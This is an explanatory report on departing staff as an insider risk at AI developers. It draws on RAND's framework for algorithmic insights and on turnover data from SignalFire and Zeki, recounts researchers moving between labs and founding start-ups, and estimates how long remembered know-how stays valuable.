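# Departing employees and staff mobility as an insider risk at AI developers

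## Why can someone who leaves an AI developer still be a security risk?

Someone who leaves an AI developer still remembers the work, and may also have kept files or an account that nobody closed. Companies that train advanced AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, depend on the secrecy of their trained models and the methods for making them. Their researchers and engineers know many of those secrets, and some leave to join rivals, found start-ups or return to universities. Security specialists use the term insider risk for harm from an organisation's own people, and many of their safeguards work by controlling what current staff can open, copy and change. Someone who has left should have no badge or login, so those safeguards have little left to control.

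A leaver is anyone who has decided to leave an AI developer, is serving notice, or has left. Most departures involve no wrongdoing. Changing employers is lawful, and people are often hired for the experience they gained in a previous job. Leavers are a security problem only when they take or pass on something that belongs to the employer, sometimes without realising it.

### Where leavers fall in the definition of an insider

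An insider is someone whose authorised access, authority or knowledge could harm the organisation if they or someone else misused it. Access means being able to enter a building, open a file or run a system. Authority is the power to approve and instruct, such as by signing off a code change or granting a colleague permissions. Knowledge covers both the technical work and the organisation around it, including who holds which secret and which security rules people ignore. People who resign keep this knowledge, even if the employer properly revokes their access and authority by their last day.

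Three further terms come from nuclear security, where planners have worked on insider threats for decades. An active insider takes actions such as copying files or disabling an alarm, while a passive insider only supplies information to someone else. A design basis threat is the written description of the adversaries that a site's security must defeat. If that description covers only people with current access, the site's planners don't have to prepare for people who used to have access.

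US government definitions differ on whether insider threats include people who have left an organisation. *Defining Insider Threats*, a page from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, which includes leavers. But it defines the insider threat as the danger that an insider will use authorised access to do harm, and a leaver without accounts has no such access. CISA's later fact sheet, *Insider Threats 101* (2024), widens the threat to "authorized access or special understanding", so knowledge alone can qualify. The National Insider Threat Task Force had a narrower definition, quoted in the archived web guide *Insider Threat Mitigation*, which covers "any person with authorized access" but doesn't mention past access.

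CISA's expanded insider threat guide adds material on involuntary separations, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Unlike a researcher whom the employer dismisses, one who resigns for a better offer chooses when to leave and can prepare for it.

Work on AI developers tends to start from access too. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) describes insider threats as employees or contractors with privileged access who misuse, steal or tamper with internal models. It proposes that developers report how many people hold each tier of access and how the company monitors them. This focus suits a paper on internal model use, because a person needs some route into the company's systems to misuse an unreleased model. But it leaves out former engineers who no longer have access but know how to train the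 company's next model.

### Model weights and algorithmic insights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, stored in large files. An algorithmic insight is a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. The term comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a July 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. The report's examples include the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), reinforcement learning from human feedback (which uses people's preferences between answers to improve a model), and quantisation (which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it takes less computing power and memory to run). The report excludes general knowledge already public, unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation.

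The difference between weights and insights matters when someone leaves. Nobody can memorise a frontier model's weights, and a developer can keep them on a few guarded servers. RAND's earlier framework for weights already required this at the second of its five security levels, which bars weights from laptops. Insights are much harder to gather in one place because they are spread over code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads, and some are small enough to explain in a short conversation. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues coded their expert discussions, they described insights as ideas that a person could share in a 30-minute call.

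Stolen weights and stolen insights also have different uses. Someone with the weights can run the model immediately, without doing any research. An insight doesn't provide a working model, but a developer with the necessary computing power, data and engineers can apply it to successive generations of models. A rival laboratory that hires a departing employee may well have all three, which would make it far better able to use the insight than most thieves, even if nobody there has asked for anything improper.

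Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is roughly a threefold gain each year. The figure covers progress across the whole field, much of it published openly, so it doesn't measure what any one person could take with them. Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks.

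### The stages of a departure

Take an invented researcher, Hanna, who works on training methods at one developer and will move to a rival.

While Hanna is deciding to leave, she can still access everything her job allows, and how much that is depends on her employer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fictional company that follows what they call current best practice. It encrypts and logs its messages, but any employee who can log in can open any team's repository and read a complete training recipe. At the next security level, a team lead would give a colleague from another team only a summary. Software that learns each person's normal usage might flag a sudden burst of downloads, though the RAND team introduces it only at the third of their five levels. No software can detect a decision to resign, and if Hanna reads documents with her new job in mind, it looks to her employer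 like ordinary work.

Once Hanna gives notice, her employer knows she is leaving. She may still need some of her access to hand over projects, and she may still sit in on meetings about future plans. Her manager can now narrow her permissions, remove her power to approve changes and review past logs. Reviewing the logs is important because anyone who planned to take files had a strong reason to do it before giving notice. Some employers use garden leave, a paid notice period in which the person stays employed but does no work and has no access.

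On an employee's last day, the employer closes her accounts, collects her laptop and badge, and reminds her of her duty of confidentiality. If all this works, she no longer has access or authority. But the employer can check this only against its own records, which will not list a private cloud folder, a photograph of a whiteboard on a personal phone, or a password that a team shared informally. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend that employers confirm that leavers have returned or deleted data in their personal accounts, but in practice employers must rely partly on the leaver's word.

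After Hanna joins a rival, she can no longer reach her old employer's systems, but she remembers which methods worked, which ones wasted half a year, and which former colleagues know the rest. She can pass this on just by answering a question in a design meeting. Her knowledge is most useful to someone else during these months, when her old employer sees the least. It sees roughly what the public sees, which is papers, job titles and finished products. Some techniques show in a product's behaviour, but a subtle training trick may leave no sign that an outsider could notice. Even if a similar method does turn up, the rival may have found it independently.

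### Four kinds of leaver

Hanna's story could turn out in several ways, and the ways differ in what an employer can prevent or prove.

Some departing employees take code, documents or, at worst, model weights. They usually copy the files before their last day, while their access is still valid, which makes them active insiders who later resign. Copying tends to leave traces on the employer's machines, which the employer can find if it looks in time.

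Other leavers still have access that works. A cloud account stays open, a shared document still accepts a private email address, or a key that lets one program log in to another still works because nobody replaced it. This can be an oversight, and the leaver may never notice or use the access. Software keys are especially hard to revoke because they often belong to a system, so closing one person's account does not cancel them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat an earlier finding that 5.5 in every 1,000 commits on GitHub, the code-hosting site, contain unprotected secrets of this sort. A definition based on authorised access also fits this case poorly, because the leaver still has access but is no longer authorised to use it.

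Leavers who take only what they remember are much more common, since everyone who has done technical work remembers some of it. The developer has no file to find and no account to close, and the person may be unable to say which parts of what they know are secret and which are ordinary professional skill. Even the idea of a passive insider fits poorly, because Hanna passes nothing to a burglar or a spy when she uses what she knows in her own new job, at a company that hired her openly.

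Finally, some leavers speak publicly about safety, saying that their former employer rushed a test, broke a promise or underrates a danger. They may reveal confidential details or none, and the company may be harmed only because the criticism is right. Treating such people as thieves would deter warnings that the public has an interest in hearing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list whistleblower protection alongside exit procedures among their second-level measures, but the protection they describe lets staff report security concerns without reprisal and does not settle what a former employee may say to a newspaper.

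### RAND's assessment of former employees

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors, or distinct ways an adversary could obtain an insight without authorisation. They took 38 from RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights and added six specific to insights. One of the six is "risks from former employees". The others are drawing secrets out of staff in casual conversation, watching or listening from outside a building, planting devices inside it, reading screens over people's shoulders, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. They class former employees under human intelligence, the espionage term for methods that target people, alongside bribery, extortion and seduction.

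According to the catalogue's entry on former employees, they are a risk because of the information they hold, whether in digital form, on paper or other physical media, or as knowledge. They might pass it on under pressure, for money, out of ideology, to advance a career at a competitor, or by accident, and many may not realise that what they know is proprietary. The suggested remedies are confidentiality agreements, screening during offboarding (the employer's steps from the first notice of a departure until after the last day), and a clear explanation of the possible consequences of unauthorised sharing. The entry does not cover accounts that stay open, which fall under the catalogue's separate vectors for credentials and faulty configuration.

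The entry includes only one real case. In a 2025 indictment, US prosecutors accused a Chinese national at a large American technology firm of uploading proprietary technical information before leaving to start a company. This case does little to support treating former employees as a new kind of risk, because that argument depends on what they remember, and this employee allegedly took files.

Experts consulted by the RAND team judged this route feasible even for the weakest of five classes of adversary, roughly one person with limited expertise, a few days, up to $1,000 and no existing access to the organisation. Exposed passwords and misconfigured systems were in the same group. The team attributes the success of these routes mainly to human and process failures on the defender's side, so the attacker needs little skill. The rating is a slightly odd fit for leavers, because the team places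 insiders in the third class, alongside criminal syndicates, and does not say where a former employee acting alone belongs. It probably means that even an amateur could learn something valuable from a former employee who was willing to talk, or careless.

Twenty experts took part, ten at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten by worksheet. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, searched the literature and later collected comments on a draft. Four participants had a background in security engineering, four in security leadership, three in human intelligence attacks and one in AI research. The panel had reasonable expertise for judging how secrets leak, but little for judging how much of a laboratory's work a departing researcher can rebuild from memory.

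The numbers behind the ratings are also missing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for the full scores, but it covers compartmentalisation (dividing information so that each person knows only the part the job requires) and contains no scores. Readers therefore cannot tell how strongly the experts agreed about former employees, or how this route compared with the other 43. The descriptions of the scale also differ. In one passage the experts gave yes-or-no ratings that the team converted to five points, and in another they rated from 1 to 5 directly. Most importantly, the experts judged only whether the route could work. They did not estimate how many leavers use it or how much damage results, and a panel of this kind could hardly have done so.

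## How often do AI staff change employers or found start-ups?

The best-known estimate is that between a tenth and a fifth of the people who join a leading AI developer leave in each of their first two years. Like most such estimates, it comes from an outside firm that reconstructs careers from LinkedIn profiles and other public sources. Such data can show who left and often where they went, but not whether they took anything with them.

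### Turnover at individual developers

The estimate comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that uses career data to help its portfolio companies recruit. It found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta as a whole (LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI staff separately). If recruits left at a constant rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of those remaining each year and OpenAI about 18%. In a later report, SignalFire (2026) put yearly attrition among engineers at twelve large technology companies at about 9%. This is only loosely comparable, because the retention figures cover all kinds of employee and follow only new recruits, who are probably more likely to leave than longer-serving staff.

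These figures are also getting old. The Anthropic employees in the sample joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, and the analysis stops in 2024, before Meta's recruiting drive of summer 2025. SignalFire's 2026 report gives no new retention figures for AI developers. Anthropic and OpenAI are also so small and young that their retention is hard to assess, according to *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025), from the news site Semafor.

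*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, reports newer data from Zeki Data, a British firm. Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, and may have missed some people in the roles it covered. Its main measure is the number of people a company hires for each one who leaves.

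| Developer | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Technical hires per leaver (Nolan, from Zeki) | Yearly growth in technical staff (Nolan, from Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 (2025) | no figure |

A company can hire many people for each one who leaves and still lose a lot of staff. If it doubles its headcount in a year while hiring 5.7 people per leaver, it will lose about one person for every five it started with. The ratio of hires to leavers can also fall because hiring slows, even if departures don't rise. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 three years later, and Nolan doesn't say how much of the drop came from departures.

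The two firms disagree about Anthropic. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were growing their engineering teams only two to three times as fast as they were losing people. That report covers an earlier period and counts ordinary software engineers, which may explain part of the gap, but the difference between 22 and 3 is large. Both firms rank Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Meta, and that ranking is more reliable than any single number.

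The same SignalFire report does not cover length of stay at AI developers, because they are too new to have long-term records. At large technology companies, it found that the share of engineers who stay four years fell from nearly 59% in 2015 to just over 52% in 2024. Rapid growth keeps the average stay short even if nobody leaves. If Anthropic's technical staff grew by 152% over the past year, at least three in five of them joined in that year, and at OpenAI's rate of growth the share is about half. Most of these recruits presumably worked or studied elsewhere before, so a fast-growing developer takes in other organisations' knowledge while worrying about losing its own.

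### Where leavers go

According to Zeki, 60% of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three direct competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. SignalFire found that in 2023 and 2024, eight engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic for every one who went the other way, and nearly 11 left DeepMind for Anthropic for every one who did the reverse. Anthropic was smaller than both and growing fast, so it had fewer employees who could leave and more jobs to fill.

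Even when far more people move from one AI developer to another than the other way, the number who move may be small. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer ranks the employers that Anthropic hires from most. Google (often DeepMind) and Meta lead the list, which also includes Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks but not OpenAI. OpenAI hires most from Google, Meta and Apple, and now employs more than 400 former Apple staff.

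Company averages are also of little use for judging the risk to any one secret, because only the people who worked on it know it in depth. Some of those groups have lost many of their members. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 named authors, and 13 of them have left the company, by Zeki's count. The 2023 paper on Llama, Meta's language model, had 14 authors, and TechRepublic reported that only three still worked at Meta.

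Public lists record only a small fraction of these moves. Keenable, a service that automatically compiles reports from web pages, produced two lists covering January 2025 to August 2026. *The talent war runs one way* lists 14 moves, and *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* lists 51. These lists help readers find the original news stories, but they don't show how many people move. Even the longer one includes only named technical specialists and leaders who moved directly from one leading developer to another, and only if someone wrote about the move publicly. Zeki's ten companies employ at least 20,900 technical staff. If a tenth of them left in a year, there would be about 2,000 departures, and the press would not report most of them. The unreported departures could include an engineer who has spent three years keeping large training runs from crashing and may know a great deal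 that a rival wants.

### Moving alone to a rival

The simplest route is a direct move from one developer to another. In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made personal offers to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple to staff a new unit, Superintelligence Labs, according to the trade site OODA Loop. In June, Meta hired the researchers Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai together from OpenAI's Zurich office, according to Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*, which cites Reuters.

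A year later, Google DeepMind was losing researchers. Noam Shazeer, who co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and co-led Google's Gemini models, announced in June 2026 that he was going to OpenAI. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was joining Anthropic, as Axios reported in *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper.

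An employee who moves alone takes knowledge of only their own part of the work, though a senior employee's part can be wide. Axios notes that the most sought-after researchers also bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. They also attract former colleagues. When Adler and Pritzel joined Jumper at Anthropic, the company then had three people who had worked on the same system and could fill the gaps in each other's memory.

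Employees may decide to leave well before they go. Andrew Tulloch, an AI researcher at Meta, delayed his departure until the company had launched its Muse models, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). Albergotti reports no wrongdoing, and staying to finish a launch is considerate to an employer, but it also means that someone who has already decided to leave may keep working on the company's most important project.

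### Founding a rival

Several leading AI developers were founded by people who had left another one. OpenAI researchers who were worried about safety founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab, and Barret Zoph, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, left in 2024 to join her as a co-founder.

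Several Google DeepMind staff have also left to found start-ups. David Silver, who led the research behind its game-playing systems, left after nearly 13 years to launch Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, who had been at Google for 27 years, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that unusually many research-minded people were setting up their own companies and "bringing some of their friends with them".

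Employees who leave together to found a company can choose one another, so the team can include people who between them understand the data, the training method and the hardware. A rival's recruiter can hire only those who accept an offer. The founders have no existing products or code to build on, so in the early months their knowledge is most of what the company has. A new company usually has far less computing power than a large developer, which limits how quickly it can use that knowledge, though a billion-dollar first funding round lets it get more computing power sooner.

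Start-ups also lose people. Meta hired the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence in 2025. By the summer of 2026, four co-founders had left Thinking Machines within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. A secret that founders bring to a start-up can therefore reach a third company within a year or two, even if the first developer never deals with that company.

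### Returning to a former employer

Some staff return to a former employer. Zoph rejoined OpenAI in early 2026, and Fortune (2026) covered other Thinking Machines staff leaving for OpenAI in the same month. He returned as head of enterprise sales, a job with less obvious use for research secrets, and had left again by June, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026). Lilian Weng, another Thinking Machines co-founder, announced her departure that summer. Within days, according to The Information, she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. Several of Meta's expensive recruits of 2025 also left quickly, some for OpenAI.

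An employee who leaves one company for another and then returns knows both companies' work. Colleagues who stayed already have the older knowledge, which is partly out of date. But what the returner learned at the second company is new to them, so the security problem is now mainly the second company's. At the first company, the returner is once again an insider with authorised access.

### Hiring a team and licensing its technology

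A large company can also hire a start-up's key staff without buying the start-up. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders call such deals "reverse-acquihires" in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026). In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of Character.AI, a chatbot company that Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas had founded after leaving Google. It also rehired both founders and hired part of their team. In June 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia hired the team behind the start-up Essential AI.

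This route can move a whole working group, along with its shared habits and half-finished ideas. It is also the most orderly, because the start-up agrees to the deal and the licence lets the new employer use what the team built there. But the start-up can license only what it owns, so the deal doesn't cover methods its engineers remember from previous jobs, which belong to someone else. Employees who stay behind also keep their knowledge, so both companies now have it.

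Shazeer has taken several of these routes. He left Google to found Character.AI, returned through a licensing deal, and moved to OpenAI two years later. He brought with him experience of Google's work from two separate periods and of Character.AI's work in between.

### Why people leave

Money is the most visible reason staff change employers. Schneier and Sanders cite a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. OpenAI has paid retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers, saying that doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. New companies often cannot match such offers. They can give founding staff shares that might become worth billions, but Fortune pointed out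 that recruits may see those shares as riskier than stock in Google or Anthropic.

Much of this pay comes as shares or options that vest, meaning that employees earn the right to them in instalments and usually give up the rest if they leave, so slow vesting encourages them to stay. OpenAI has sped up vesting for new employees, which makes its offers more attractive but means they have less to lose by leaving early. Google has also used faster vesting to try to stop rivals from hiring away its top researchers. Shazeer and Jumper both left, although Kahn thinks they probably both held such awards.

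People join companies before a stock market listing to get shares while they are cheap, and current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that this was one of the attractions of OpenAI and Anthropic. After a listing, employees who have become rich can afford to leave. Palazzolo raised that possibility in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. Axios reports that some researchers also feel they have to move soon because they expect AI systems to take over more of their work and weaken their bargaining position.

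Researchers also care about computing power, which they need to test their ideas at full scale. Many want a say in what the company builds. Several current and former DeepMind employees described frustration as the laboratory turned from open-ended science towards improving and selling Gemini. Kahn doubts that Jumper left mainly for money and suspects he saw a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic.

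Secrecy meant to protect a developer's insights may push out some of the people who know them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher review process for publications and a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, to stop competitors from benefiting. Hurd says that DeepMind's staff losses worsened around the same time. Much else was changing there, so the timing is weak evidence that the rules caused this. But researchers do value publication. Schneier and Sanders cite studies in which people accepted about 20% less pay for industry jobs that let them publish.

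Others leave over safety or the company's purpose, as Anthropic's founders did. According to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’*, Jacob Coxon left OpenAI in 2026, joined Anthropic, and resigned in September, accusing both companies of racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence. He had specialised in training new models, experience that rivals pay heavily for, but he left the AI industry altogether.

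## What can a leaver carry in memory, and how long does it stay useful?

People who leave an AI developer can remember a short idea almost perfectly, but a large system only in outline. Their knowledge loses value as other companies discover the same things or find something better. This can take weeks or years, and nobody has measured how long it takes for most techniques.

### Why an idea fits in memory and a model does not

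A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Reciting the weights at one per second, without stopping, would take more than 31,000 years.

The idea behind a model can be very short. On the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei explained reasoning models in a few sentences. He said a developer takes a language model that has learned by imitating text and trains it further by trial and error, letting it write at length before it answers, and that there was nothing more to it. An engineer would need far more detail to build a good one, but a researcher who heard this before the first reasoning model came out would have known what to try.

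Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how much an insight matters and how easy it is to protect. The transformer's attention mechanism, for example, is both important and easy to pass on.

### RAND's six properties of an insight

Four of the properties that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe affect how easily an insight leaks. One is complexity and size, which determine how much a person has to remember or copy. Access is the number of people who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where the insight exists, such as code, documents or someone's head. Observability is how much outsiders can work out from the product, for instance by measuring how quickly a model responds.

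The other two affect what an insight is worth to someone else. Transferability is how well the insight works on other models, hardware and tasks. Shelf life is how long it gives an advantage before others find it or something better replaces it.

Applied to three things a leaver might know, the properties give roughly this picture:

| Property | A short training trick | A full training pipeline | Knowledge that an approach failed |
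|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity and size | A few lines of code or a short description | Tens of thousands of lines of code | Often one sentence |
| Access | A small team at first, more people once it is in use | Many engineers, most of whom know only part | The team that tried it and anyone who heard the results |
| Medium | Code, messages and memory | Mainly code, with some know-how in memory | Mainly memory, old messages and abandoned code |
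| Observability | Often none | Partial, through the finished model | Almost none |
| Transferability | Often high | Low as a whole, higher for some parts | Uncertain, because the cause of failure may be local |
| Shelf life | Weeks to years | Years as a whole, though parts change often | Until others test it or conditions change |

Hanna, the invented researcher who moves to a rival, could describe a training trick in her first week, and her new colleagues could try it on a small model before relying on it. She also remembers how the pipeline's parts fit together and which ones tend to break. That might save the rival from some poor design choices, but its engineers would still have to write the system and get it working on their own hardware.

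The same insight often exists in code, documents and memory at once, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not assign separate protections to each type of insight.

Hanna may also know more than her permissions suggest. Coding assistants with access to a company's whole codebase can reveal one team's methods in the suggestions they give another team. So she could remember a technique from a repository she had no permission to open.

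Even a small start-up could use some insights almost immediately. Techniques for improving a model after its main training, or for running it more efficiently, often cost little to apply and may work on models that anyone can download.

### Knowing what failed

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define insights to include any know-how that would meaningfully speed up someone else's progress. Knowing what to avoid can do that, although the examples they list are all techniques that worked.

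Suppose Hanna's old team spent six weeks testing a method on 1,000 chips and then gave up. She could save her new colleagues about a million chip-hours by telling them not to try it, without describing anything her old employer uses. Even if the law protects such a memory, the old employer would struggle to discover that she had shared it, because skipping an experiment leaves no trace in the finished model.

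Spending by the Chinese developer DeepSeek suggests how much experiments can cost. The company reported spending $5.6 million on computing power for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research and trials. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that it spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. DeepSeek also used that hardware for other things, so the difference between the two figures is not the cost of its failed experiments. Still, the final run was clearly a small part of the effort, and much of what a leaver could save a rival is the work that came before it.

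A failure is also easy to misread. The method may have failed because of a software bug, poor data or a model that was too small. If Hanna doesn't know which, her advice could lead the rival to abandon something that would have worked. DeepMind used reinforcement learning, already a well-established method, to beat the world champion at Go years before developers used it to build reasoning models. Anyone who had seen it work poorly on an early language model would have been wrong to rule it out for later ones.

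### Are good ideas or engineering skills harder to come by?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a short conversation could convey many of the key algorithmic secrets. He thought that if American developers protected the secrets they found on the way to artificial general intelligence, the advantage could easily be worth having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

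He compared AI developers with quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to choose investments. Several people had told him they could give a competitor enough information in an hour to wipe out their firm's advantage. Yet these firms keep their secrets, and he thought AI developers could too. He estimated that only dozens of people at a developer need to know how to implement a given breakthrough, although more need to know the general idea.

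Amodei said on Cheeky Pint that other companies tend to discover simple ideas independently or hear about them before long. As the field matures, he thinks, more of a company's advantage comes from things that are difficult to engineer or simply tedious to do. Groups hold this know-how collectively, so it is harder to leak. When his interviewer, John Collison, reminded him of an earlier remark about $100 million secrets that were only a few lines of code, Amodei agreed that some secrets are like that and said that Anthropic limits who knows them.

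Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner offered measurements, and Amodei's view also suits his company. In Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism* (2025), he recalled pitching Anthropic to investors as a company that knew how to build models more cheaply than its better-funded competitors. That pitch would be less attractive if one departing engineer could take the advantage elsewhere. Aschenbrenner was arguing for much stricter security with government help, which looks more urgent if a few sentences can give away a breakthrough.

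The usefulness of a bare idea depends largely on whether the leaver's new employer already has the engineers to apply it. Even if rivals will eventually discover a simple idea themselves, getting it several months early could be very valuable to them.

Amodei also told Big Technology Podcast that every new version of Claude, Anthropic's model, includes improvements to its architecture, data and training methods. If the gains come from many changes by different teams, one leaver is unlikely to know them all but may know one very well, and that could be the one a rival lacks.

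### Why one person may be unable to rebuild a system

Some of what engineers know is tacit knowledge, or know-how that is gained by practice and hard to write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. An experienced engineer may look at a training run and sense that something is wrong well before they can explain why.

In work that began with *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. None succeeded using only written information, or with help only from a go-between who had never built one. Even scientists who could talk freely to someone with a working laser usually needed a long period of contact, and some still failed.

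Collins's findings suggest that the person who has seen the most confidential documents is not always the most useful recruit. A manager may know every team's plans but be unable to carry out any of them, while a less senior engineer may know how to keep a large training run going. An engineer who joins a rival can also work alongside new colleagues for months, the kind of contact that helped the laser builders. Someone who obtains a stolen document gets no such help, a problem weapons programmes have also faced.

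An AI training system is much larger than a laboratory laser, and engineers often depend on colleagues more than they notice. Hanna may know how to choose the training settings but not how another team cleaned the data or kept thousands of chips working together. If she had also taken the code, she would need to remember less, because code can preserve many details exactly. But she still might not understand why a colleague had chosen a particular setting, or what to do when it stopped working.

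A team that moves together brings many of these missing pieces with it. Anthropic's founding is an example. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said that he and a group at OpenAI had been among the first to recognise scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computing power and training data. The group left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic.

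The basic idea was already public by then, because Amodei and other researchers had published a paper on it in January 2020. But the founders had also worked together and had experience of training large models. By Amodei's account, they had a first version of Claude shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, less than two years after they left. They also raised money and hired other people, so their shared experience wasn't the only reason for their progress. Still, the published idea was not enough in this case. Anyone could read the paper, but Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that until recently only three to five companies could build frontier models.

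### How long an insight gives an advantage

Reasoning models give a rough idea of how long a major insight can stay useful. By November 2023, OpenAI had a project called Q*, which is widely regarded as a forerunner of its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek published its own reasoning model and training method in January 2025. Someone who left OpenAI in late 2023 with knowledge of Q* could have been about 10 months ahead of o1's release and 14 months ahead of DeepSeek's publication.

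This is only one case, and other developers may have been working on similar methods before they published anything. It also involves an unusually visible insight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an example of something outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer. A less visible insight could stay secret for longer.

A safety researcher outside the AI companies guessed that access to one company's private information is about as useful as seeing all the public information and rumours about AI two and a half months early. Company employees whom the researcher asked tended to give similar answers. The researcher was not very sure of the estimate, and nobody has tested it with a proper survey.

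The estimate is also a poor guide to what a rival could gain by hiring someone. It measures how useful the information is for making AI safer, and the researcher considered technical advances in algorithms the least important part of that information. The researcher also talks regularly to company staff and so already knows more than most outsiders. And the estimate leaves out the skill that employees gain by running experiments. Two and a half months might be far too short for a team's engineering know-how, and too long for a minor trick that several companies are about to discover.

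Estimates of algorithmic progress show what such a head start might be worth. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a rate at which the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer two and a half months behind in all its methods needs about 24% more computing power. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of producing a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year, in which case the same delay would raise the cost by about a third. A developer a year behind would need nearly three times the computing power on the first estimate and pay about four times as much on the second.

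These calculations probably overstate what one leaver can bring, since no single employee knows everything that puts a company ahead. The estimates are also rough and somewhat dated. The first uses data that end in 2023, before reasoning models, and Amodei gave his figure in early 2025 without explaining how he calculated it.

More computing power can partly make up for worse methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, about eight months of growth would offset a threefold disadvantage in efficiency. A company that cannot afford the chips to keep up has more reason to look for better methods, including by hiring people who know them.

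In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that in some weeks Anthropic makes running its models about 20% more efficient. Eight such gains would together make a system more than four times as efficient, so any single one soon accounts for only a small part of the total. But a rival that lacks one of these improvements still gets less work from each chip, unless a newer method has replaced it.

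A leaver's insight gives the new employer an advantage from when the company gets it working until it would have found the insight anyway. Suppose Hanna's new employer would have discovered her training trick in six months and needs two months to make it work. If she starts immediately, the company gains a four-month advantage. If she first takes three months of garden leave, the advantage is only one month. If her knowledge would have taken three years to develop, the same delay makes little difference.

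### Knowledge of the security system

Leavers also know how their former employer protects its secrets. This knowledge could help someone steal a model, though it wouldn't help a rival build one. For example, a leaver may remember which alerts nobody checks, which manager approves requests without reading them, and who has access to the best training methods.

Knowing the right names, project titles and office slang would be especially useful for deceiving staff, because it helps an outsider pose as a colleague more convincingly. It could also help the outsider choose whom to approach at a conference. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues considered methods that target people the most serious type of threat. Hanna might give away useful details just by complaining about her old job.

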